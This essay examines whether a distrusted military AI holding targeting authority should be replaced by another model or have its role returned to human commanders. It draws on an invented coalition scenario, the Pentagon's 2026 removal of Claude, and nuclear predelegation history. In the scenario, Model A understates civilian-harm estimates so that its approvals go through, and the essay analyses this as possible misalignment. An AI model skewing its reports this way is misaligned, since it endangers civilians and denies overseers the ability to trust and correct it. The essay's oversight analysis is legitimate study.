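# Replacing a wartime AI model versus returning its command role to humans

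## What it means to take a command role away from an AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan strikes, while human officers keep the authority to order an attack. A military could also let an AI model, a trained system of the kind behind Claude or Gemini, order some attacks by itself. If it did so in wartime and later came to distrust the model, it could install another model or return the command role to human commanders. Both steps remove the distrusted model, but only the second puts humans back in charge of those decisions.

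### The terms

A *command role* is a set of military decisions, such as approving targets or assigning forces, that the holder may make without asking anyone else first. *Decision support* is AI output that a human commander may accept or reject before anything happens. If no human responds, a strike ordered by an AI in a command role goes ahead, while a strike proposed as decision support waits for an answer.

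The same question resolves a middle case, in which a system acts on its own while a person watches and may stop it. Military writers call that person "on the loop", as opposed to a person "in the loop", who starts or approves each action. If a strike goes ahead unless the person on the loop stops it, the machine holds a command role and the person holds a veto.

A command role also differs from an autonomous weapon. The standard definition, which Brookings reproduces in a glossary of AI terms, covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Such a weapon picks targets within a mission that somebody else ordered. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which operate only while forces carry out a mission, from decision-support systems, which are used across several phases of targeting,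 though it adds that the line can blur in use. An AI in a command role would decide which missions happen. It would work across several phases, as a decision-support system does, but its decisions would be final, as an autonomous weapon's are.

A *misaligned model* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A model can be inaccurate without being misaligned. One that often mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may have no aim that its users would object to, and more or better training data may well fix the problem. Misalignment is harder to establish than inaccuracy because a misaligned model may give correct answers most of the time and go wrong only when its aim conflicts with the task.

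*Replacement* means removing one model and giving its role to another. The model that holds the role now is the *incumbent*, and the one that takes over is the *successor*. *Return of the role* means giving the decisions back to human commanders, even if a model stays on as an adviser.

### A running example

In this invented case, a coalition at war runs a targeting post that receives 600 proposed targets a day and approves, refuses or postpones each one. A *delegation order* is a written document that grants decision authority and states who or what holds it, within what limits and for how long. The order for this post names Model A, whose approvals go straight to the units that carry out the strikes. Model A has held the post for two years, ruling on a target every 2.4 minutes around the clock, or about 438,000 in all.

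After a ceasefire, investigators review the records and find that Model A's estimates of civilian harm were too low only on targets where an accurate estimate would have forced a refusal. A model that had come to value approvals for their own sake would produce that pattern, but a sound model using an inaccurate map of where people live might also produce it. The investigators suspect that Model A is misaligned but cannot prove it.

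The invented figure of 600 is lower than the real ones. Maven Smart System, the AI platform that US forces use for targeting, could process around 1,000 targets a day before its operators added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarised. During the 2026 war with Iran, one expert told CBS News that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. Those systems handed their results to human commanders, whereas the example gives the AI command authority.

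The coalition can keep Model A in the system or remove it, and can leave the command role with an AI or give it to people, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | An AI holds the role | Humans hold the role |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A stays** | No change. Model A goes on ruling on the 600 targets. | Return of the role, with Model A reduced to an adviser. Officers rule on the targets and Model A recommends. |
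| **Model A goes** | Replacement. Model B rules on the 600 targets. | Return of the role, with Model B, or no model at all, as adviser. Officers rule on the targets. |

Keeping Model A but limiting it to advice is easy to overlook as an option, though it may be the step a military can take soonest. Removing software that is used throughout a headquarters can be slow. Olson (2026) reported in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the model was so deeply built into Pentagon systems that removing it would take months. Removing a model's authority requires no new software contract, so the coalition could rewrite the delegation order and put officers in the post the same day, before it settles whether to adopt Model B.

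The weakness of this outcome is that Model A, if it is misaligned, still writes the estimates that the officers read. They can reject a recommendation, but they will have trouble rejecting a false casualty figure that looks like all the others, and they may never hear of an option that Model A left out. The role has gone back to humans by the definitions above, but how far this resolves the coalition's concern depends on how well the officers can check Model A's output.

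Replacing Model A with Model B may eliminate Model A's fault, but it brings no human closer to the decision.

### How far real delegation has gone

The Pentagon most recently set out its official position on 25 June 2026, when it unveiled Agent Network, a programme meant to give commanders options sooner after intelligence arrives. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense). The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, for Europe and for Central and South America. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously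 select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

The programme nonetheless has a wide scope. Perez reported for the trade publication MeriTalk that its first uses will include predictive targeting, and that its agents will recommend courses of action while people supervise. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office describes decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. But scope is separate from authority, so a system that only gives a commander options is decision support, however many of those steps it covers.

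On the day the Pentagon announced Agent Network, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new edition of its "Joint Targeting" doctrine in April without releasing it. Amoussou (2026) gives a full account of the report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The revised text complicates the simple picture of humans in charge because it allows for systems in which AI starts certain steps of the process and a human supervises. Under the existing rules, a human operator starts each action. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the central phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the text's warning against relying too heavily on AI output that no human has overseen.

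A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came out of several years of work and drew on lessons from recent operations. Another defence official insisted that the AI tools the department uses do not select or strike targets autonomously. The department had said nearly the same thing, word for word, about Agent Network.

The report and the denial can both be true, depending on what counts as an "action". If the AI starts a search of satellite pictures or drafts a file on a possible target, a commander still has to agree before anyone fires, so the AI is supporting decisions with less human prompting. If the AI starts the strike and the monitor can only call it off, the AI effectively holds a command role. Wondrasek takes the doctrine to mean that commanders now veto strikes the AI initiates, sometimes with seconds to do it, which goes further than the reported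 wording. In Amoussou's account, military commanders make the decision to use force throughout. Nobody outside the government can settle the point, because the only public edition dates from 2018. The official denial also concerns the tools in use now, while the doctrine allows for tools that commanders may use later.

Practice in the Iran war fits the official description, at least formally. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI tools helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision support, opens with his statement and describes a demonstration in which 20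 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Twenty people can make every final decision without being able to repeat the checking that 2,000 used to do. According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson makes much the same observation about the war itself, that commanders make the final call but are losing the ability to cross-check what it is based on.

Two further developments involve less AI command than their descriptions suggest. The retired general Ross Coffman told Schogol, of the military news site Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace humans with AI. His example, a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, is a crude autonomous weapon that does not direct anyone else's missions. The United States is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, but a human will lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets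 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will be a headquarters for the drones and robots of all the services, under a four-star officer whose name the Pentagon plans to send to the president by 7 January 2027.

The full scenario is an extrapolation, because no military has publicly given an AI model independent command, and none has had to decide what to do with a model that held it. Parts of the scenario are based on observation. AI proposes targets by the thousand, humans check less as the pace rises, and US doctrine now reportedly lets AI start steps that a person used to start. The remaining step, from starting an action under supervision to deciding on it alone, is a guess about where those developments could lead. That step would be harder for a coalition than for a single country, because its members would first have to reconcile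 their rules on human judgment. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes how the United States, Britain and NATO each word these rules differently.

### Faults in a model and faults in an arrangement

Replacement is the right remedy when the fault lies in one system. Suppose Model A underestimates civilian harm because it was rewarded in training for rulings that commanders liked. Commanders liked approvals, so the model learned to produce estimates low enough to allow them. Model B, trained by other people on different data and with different rewards, may not have the same fault. If it doesn't, replacing Model A would correct both the estimates and the rulings based on them, while keeping the speed for which the coalition delegated the role. Returning every decision to human officers would be a more drastic remedy than this one defect requires. The coalition would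 still have to check that Model B is free of the fault.

Replacing a model does not fix faults in the data, software and procedures around it. In *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think*, a Lawfare interview (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues that AI targeting is a stack of surveillance, data pipelines and battle management software rather than a model that an army downloads. If Model A's estimates were too low because of a bad population map in that stack, Model B will use the same map. Time pressure also remains after a change of model. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that short decision windows and automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's answer, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a person with only seconds to veto a machine's decision no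 longer controls it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). These warnings concern humans who supervise machines, so they apply to a machine in command only by inference, but the haste and misplaced trust they describe are not specific to any model. Returning the role to humans can fail for the same reason. An officer who replaces Model A but has its estimates on the screen and 2.4 minutes for each target will probably approve much the same list.

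## What a model replacement changes: the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026, during the war with Iran, the US Department of War removed Claude, a model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, from its networks and gave the work to models from other companies. Claude only advised, so its removal cannot show what happens when a command role changes hands. But officials, contractors and judges have publicly described the removal in enough detail to show which parts of a military AI system leave with the model and which stay.

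### The quarrel over usage limits

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. US defence and intelligence agencies had by then used the model for about a year.

Much of what is known about the break comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two restrictions, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

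Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that legislators never had in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, offered several times to help remove Claude if the department preferred another supplier.

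The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide how the military could use its model. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained of a large grey area around the two forbidden uses, and thought it unworkable to negotiate case by case or to have Claude unexpectedly block an application. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon later said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", and Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

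Each side had a point. A ban on a whole class of uses is different from a veto over a particular strike, and these bans were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see the department's prompts nor enforce the limits by technical means. But someone has to judge whether a given use falls within the class. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations, its government customers had only ever given positive feedback on Claude's performance. But emails between the two sides mentioned a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts.

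### The phase-out

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of War, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to guard against adversaries sabotaging national security systems through their suppliers. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

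The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order banning Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that American forces were using the model in the campaign. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, expected over a month to pass before the department could even start moving those operations to a replacement (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

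Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but after protests from the public and its own staff, it hastily added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI's deal thus restored, in some form, one of the two disputed restrictions. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

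On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Trump's order and more than a month past the deadline, and nobody has explained the delay, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting.

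The two accounts conflict on Maven. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, former defence officials and contractors who mostly spoke anonymously, said the military kept using Claude until late September for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Genbeta also reports that Claude remained in Maven for more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Michael spoke under his own name, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had strong reason to present the change as finished. Perhaps Maven's main functions had switched while a few teams stayed connected to Claude, though that is hard to reconcile with his claim that all the work had moved.

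In the running example, it would be serious if people close to the work could disagree by months about when Model A stopped running. A coalition that had ordered Model A out of its targeting post would need to know which model had produced any given casualty estimate.

### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the challenges went to two courts. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), a district court in California heard one and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the other.

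Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in late March, but it had little practical effect. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 8 April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

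The later rulings divided the same way. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company due process. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. They warned that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026).

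None of this litigation depended on whether an AI should do the work Claude had been doing. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, so even if Anthropic had won completely, the department could still have lawfully replaced Claude.

In California, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose reasoning outsiders cannot inspect. Its remaining concern was distrust of the company, and changing suppliers is a sensible answer to that, whether or not the distrust was justified. Moving to ChatGPT or Grok would not have solved the problem if the worry had been that nobody could see how the model reached its answers.

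### The system, layer by layer

A model like Claude sits inside a larger system, and the phase-out affected each part of that system differently.

| Layer | What it consists of | What the phase-out did |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that produces answers | Replaced it with several rival models |
| Prompts and workflows | Written instructions and chains of automated tasks | Required Palantir to rebuild some; the extent is not public |
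| Agents | Tools that use the model to work through data | Threatened developers with the loss of those they had made |
| Certification | Security tests and approvals | Required fresh approval for the successors |
| User habits | Knowledge of when to doubt an answer | Left users to learn new faults |
| Task | Sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets | Left it alone |

The model itself is easy to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. For the engineers, this differs little from an upgrade. A deployed Claude model cannot be patched like ordinary software, according to evidence that the government did not rebut before the district court. The developer instead trains a new model to replace the old one, so the Pentagon was already replacing the whole model each time it installed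 a new version of Claude.

This time the Pentagon put in several models. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. During the phase-out, Air Force Times quoted an IT contractor who thought Claude was the best of them and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Neither man offered test results, and the models may have improved between the contractor's comments and Michael's.

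Prompts and workflows take longer to change. Two people familiar with Maven told the same newspaper that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

Claude therefore answered queries in Maven and had also helped write some of the software people used to ask them. Removing the model ends the first kind of influence immediately, but the code and prompts it helped produce keep working until somebody rewrites them. The Justice Department made a similar distinction in the California case. It told the court that the designation at issue would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid this by other means. The law firm Wiley describes the exchange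 in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Some of what Claude left behind may date from the phase-out itself. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which would remain in use after the model was gone. There is no sign that anything was wrong with these workflows, but a misaligned model's workflows might be flawed. Suppose that Model A had written the procedure that the coalition's targeting post uses to estimate civilian harm, and that this procedure produced low figures. Model B would follow the same procedure and get the same figures, and investigators who compared the two models might be reassured by the agreement.

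Developers had also built agents to sift large amounts of data, and they expected to lose them when switching to another company's product. An agent's instructions often depend on how a particular model interprets them, so they may not work the same way with another model. It is unclear how much the Pentagon relied on agents. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on the classified network and was available only in a few tightly controlled places. Both descriptions can be true if the agents only searched and sorted data.

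Certification was expected to be the slowest step. Whenever a new Claude model arrived, cloud providers and the department tested its security and gave it prompts resembling real work, then compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished the move in a little over seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or some successors may already have been partway through certification. Reviewers may also have tested less, which would be worrying because these tests are the department's main chance to find a fault in a successor before it starts work.

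Claude's users also had to adjust, because each model makes different mistakes and operators learn over months of use which answers to check. Kahn expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition, because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones. She thought the heaviest users would be most at risk.

Many of them did not want to change. One contractor said that the department's career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. Some officials and contractors were considering how to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

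In a few places, people took over the work. An official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel. The official regarded this stopgap as wasteful. It was the closest the episode came to returning the role to humans, but only the labour of searching returned, because commanders had kept their decisions throughout. Analysts could take on the searching because they still knew how to do it.

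After the Pentagon removed Claude, Maven continued to combine intelligence and help officers choose targets, using other models for the work Claude had done. Its share of the military's work was also growing. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. The remark does not date those changes, and some may have come before the dispute. Even so, by the time Claude was removed, the platform mattered more to the military than any one model inside it.

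### Replacement as standing policy

Before it fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon had already decided to change its models often. The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January, seven weeks before Trump's order. In it, Hegseth wrote that his department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The memo also launched Agent Network and called for "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, the demand on which the talks with Anthropic later broke down.

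Hegseth also wanted systems to make such changes easy. He wrote that their design must allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", and he required interfaces documented well enough for an outside company to connect a new part without the main contractor's help. If Maven had fully met that standard, Palantir might have had less to rebuild.

If a standard interface lets a military remove a model quickly, the military can also quickly try working without one, provided that its people can still do the job. But the memo's incentives favour keeping a model in place. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure how much people used each AI system and what difference it made, and he wanted future funding to depend mainly on those measures. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems would face a budget review.

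Another sentence in the memo may refer to misalignment. Hegseth asked his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define "alignment". If he meant the word as AI researchers use it, he was telling them to field models whose aims might be somewhat wrong, and the policy would tolerate some of the fault for which the coalition distrusts Model A. In a bureaucracy the word can also mean agreement between offices, and the surrounding paragraph, about speed of adoption, fits either sense.

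Under a rule of this kind, Model A in the running example could hardly have stayed in the post for two years. If the coalition had changed models every three months, eight of them would have shared the 438,000 rulings, at about 55,000 each. A bad model would have done less harm before the coalition replaced it, but the investigators would have had a much shorter record on which to judge each model. The coalition would also have made each replacement on schedule, without anybody having to ask whether a model should hold the post.

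### How far the case resembles the scenario

The Pentagon did not remove Claude for being misaligned. The closest anyone came to alleging this was in a memo of 2 March, where Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" and of a model that might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He attributed these dangers to the company's hostility. According to evidence before the district court, a deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department tests every new model before using it.

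A military's reason for replacing a model affects how much else it would have to replace. The Pentagon's quarrel was with a supplier, so it could keep any workflow that still ran under the new models and rebuild the ones that broke. A military that distrusted the model itself would have to review everything the model had helped to write, because a workflow with a harmful bias may still run well.

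Claude also had no command role, so removing it transferred no authority to anyone. Kahn told Scientific American that it had no connection to "effectors", the systems that act on the physical world, so it could summarise intelligence but could not launch a weapon. The Pentagon could replace it slowly because a human could still reject whatever it produced. A coalition with Model A in command would not have that protection. At 600 targets a day, Model A would make another 132,000 rulings in the 220 days that the Pentagon took to remove Claude, unless the coalition first rewrote the delegation order.

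## Authority that belongs to a post and not to its holder

Armies attach authority to the post because commanders die, retire and change jobs. Under US Army Regulation 600-20, which sets the Army's policy on command, an officer exercises command by virtue of office, by holding a military grade and an assignment to a particular command. An officer who gives up the assignment loses that authority, and the next one has all of it from the first day. If a commander dies, falls ill or goes on leave, the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit takes over. The Army doesn't have to decide again whether the unit should have a commander or what that commander may do.

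Max Weber, the German sociologist, described such arrangements in general terms in *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920. He wrote that officials in a modern bureaucracy do not own their posts, and that subordinates obey them only because the officials hold those posts under impersonal rules. He contrasted this with charismatic authority, which rests on followers' faith in one person and falls into crisis when that person dies. An army that relied on charismatic authority would have to settle who was in charge each time a commander was killed.

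Weber also noticed that an apparatus of this kind will work for almost anyone who gets control of it. He wrote that when an enemy occupies a country, the officials keep working, and the occupier needs to replace only the people at the top. The strike units in the running example similarly obey the targeting post, so they would carry out Model B's first approval as promptly as they had carried out Model A's.

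The same continuity can keep a delegation in force after the reasons for it have gone. A general might delegate a power because radio links are poor, without writing that reason into the order. When the links improve, the power still belongs to the post, and the next officer learns it with the rest of the job. Someone has to decide to end the delegation, but nobody is responsible for raising the question.

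### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower agreed that certain senior commanders could use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a further order from him. Historians call this predelegation. Much of what they know about it comes from papers that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, got declassified. The government still withholds some passages.

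Officials took until 1959 to finish the detailed instructions. They let a commander act when an attack left no time for a decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place. The fear was that a Soviet strike would destroy Washington, or cut it off, before anyone there could give an order. But Eisenhower worried that somebody down the chain of command might do something foolish, and he disliked having the arrangement on paper.

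The instructions identified the authorized officers by command, such as Strategic Air Command or Atlantic Command. Under terms like these, Admiral Robert Dennison acquired the power by taking over Atlantic Command in early 1960. Eisenhower did not have to consider whether Dennison in particular should have it.

The delegation also stayed in force after the president who made it left office. Ten days after John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about it in a memo. A subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president, Bundy wrote, "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy had not granted this power himself, but he left it in place. In June 1962 he instead changed the hardware, ordering coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the American nuclear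 weapons assigned to NATO forces. An officer without the code could not arm such a weapon, even if his instructions allowed him to use it.

Lyndon Johnson inherited the delegation in November 1963, when Kennedy was shot. During the 1964 election campaign, his opponent, Barry Goldwater, wanted to give NATO's commander more say over battlefield nuclear weapons. Johnson told voters that the president had to make the decision to use such weapons. In the month he said this, Bundy sent him a summary of the existing plans for using them in an emergency.

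Johnson narrowed the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, in October 1968. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, they had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was conventional. After the change, commanders could respond against the attacker alone, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old arrangement dangerous.

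It had taken more than eleven years and three presidents to get that far, and the delegation itself survived. The original reason for it had meanwhile weakened, because the United States now had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a first strike, and since 1961 the Air Force had kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock. A president might still have granted the power afresh in 1968, but the delegation stayed in force without needing to be renewed.

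Kennedy knew about the delegation within days and Johnson had a summary of the plans, so ignorance does not explain this. There was also a good argument for making the power outlive the president. Eisenhower had created it for an attack that might kill him, so a delegation that lapsed on his death would have failed when it was needed. A coalition at war could similarly argue that its targeting post must keep operating when a model crashes. That is a reason to have a successor ready to take over at once, but not a reason to choose another model over a human.

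### Whether an AI can hold a post

Regulation 600-20 does not mention AI, but it excludes a model from command. The president is the only civilian who may command, and everyone else must be a member of the armed forces with a military grade, which a model does not have. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June, is consistent with this, since it defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes, and a model is not an individual in any ordinary sense. But an army can rewrite its regulations and a president can withdraw a memorandum, so neither would stop a government that had decided to put a model in command.

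The law of war is harder to change. The Hague Regulations of 1907 give militias the rights of lawful fighters only if, among other things, they are commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 repeats the condition. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has signed but never ratified, extends it to all armed forces, requiring a command that answers to its own side for its subordinates' conduct. Commanders must also prevent breaches of the law and, where appropriate, punish them. Lawyers call this requirement responsible command.

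A model could issue orders, and it might be better than some officers at refusing unlawful ones. But no court can try it, and nobody knows how to punish it in a way that would deter it or the next model. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual interprets the rules on attacks as imposing duties on persons, not weapons. If Model A were the highest authority over the strike units, the coalition would therefore have no responsible commander.

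The treaties allow a weaker arrangement, because they require a responsible person over the force but don't require that person to make every decision. Suppose a general commands the coalition's strike forces and has signed the delegation order. Model A then rules on targets under the general's authority, and the coalition has met the formal requirement because the general is the responsible commander. But the general may not be able to do what the law requires. A commander's liability depends largely on whether he knew or should have known of a violation, and on whether he could have stopped it. A general who receives 600 rulings a day, and cannot tell why the harm estimates are low, will learn of a violation late, if at all.

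Under present law an AI probably cannot be a commander, but it could hold a post whose decisions take effect as orders while a human further up is responsible for them. Model A holds such a post. The general was responsible for the strikes when Model A ruled on them, and would be just as responsible if Model B or a team of majors did. A rule that a human must always be accountable therefore does not distinguish between replacing the model and returning its role to humans, since both satisfy it.

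### Authority on paper and decisions in practice

A system may lack the authority to make decisions that it is able to make. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril. An Altius can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether it attacks. The reverse could happen under Kennedy's locks, when an officer had the authority to act but not the ability.

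The case is harder when a commander keeps full authority but an AI system still settles the outcome. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that this is already happening. They write that AI systems on the Pentagon's networks determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how the options are presented, so the commander chooses from a set that has already been shaped. They want doctrine to specify where AI informs or speeds up a decision, and they want responsibility to stay with command. Their essay offers no measurements, so it cannot show how often the AI's ordering of the options decides the outcome. But an order about authority would not address the mechanism they describe, because on paper the commander has never given any authority up.

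Formal authority still matters because it determines what happens when the human does nothing, whose refusal the strike units must respect, and whose signature an investigator looks for afterwards.

### Two delegation orders

When a model is removed, how much authority lapses depends on how the order describes the holder. The coalition's order for the targeting post could take either of these invented forms.

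| Clause | Order naming the model | Order naming "the approved system" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Holder | Model A, version 4.1, holds the targeting post. | The approved system holds the targeting post. The technical office decides which system is approved. |
| 2. Power | Model A may approve, refuse or postpone any proposed target. Units will carry out its approvals. | The approved system may approve, refuse or postpone any proposed target. Units will carry out its approvals. |
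| 3. Limit | Model A must refuse any target on which it expects more than ten civilian deaths. | The approved system must refuse any target on which it expects more than ten civilian deaths. |
| 4. Term | This order ends after one year, or when Model A, version 4.1, leaves the post. | This order stays in force until the commanding general revokes it. |
| 5. Vacancy | When this order ends, officers rule on targets. | When no approved system is running, officers rule on targets until one is. |

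Suppose the coalition now removes Model A. Under the order that names Model A, clause 4 ends the arrangement. The power in clause 2 lapses because it belonged only to Model A, and the officers take over under clause 5. The coalition can install Model B only if the general signs a new order, and the general will have to read the sentence that gives an AI the power to approve strikes.

The limit of ten deaths in clause 3 also lapses, because it bound only Model A. The officers who take over can approve a strike that Model A would have had to refuse, unless another rule stops them. A coalition that wants to keep the limit should put it in a separate order that binds whoever holds the post.

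Under the other order, the power in clause 2 survives the removal of Model A. It is dormant while clause 1 has no system to refer to, and the officers fill in under clause 5. When the technical office puts Model B on its list, the power revives with the same scope and no end date, and the officers step aside. The limit revives too, though it now depends on Model B's estimates. The technical office has done its job of judging whether Model B works, but nobody has judged whether an AI should go on approving strikes, and the general may not even have known that the question was open.

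An order that names a specific model would, if read strictly, also end when the developer fixed a small bug and released version 4.2. A military that followed Hegseth's January memo, with new models ready within 30 days of their release, might need the general to sign a new order every few months. After the fifth or sixth, the signature could become a formality. A coalition could avoid some of this by naming "the approved system" and adding a short term, say 90 days. The power would then pass from one model to the next without paperwork, but it would expire unless the general renewed it.

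### Rules that bind suppliers

Few current or proposed rules on military AI apply to a post, as a delegation order does. Most apply to a company that supplies a model or to a weapon system that uses one, so a military can often comply by changing the model and leaving the role as it was.

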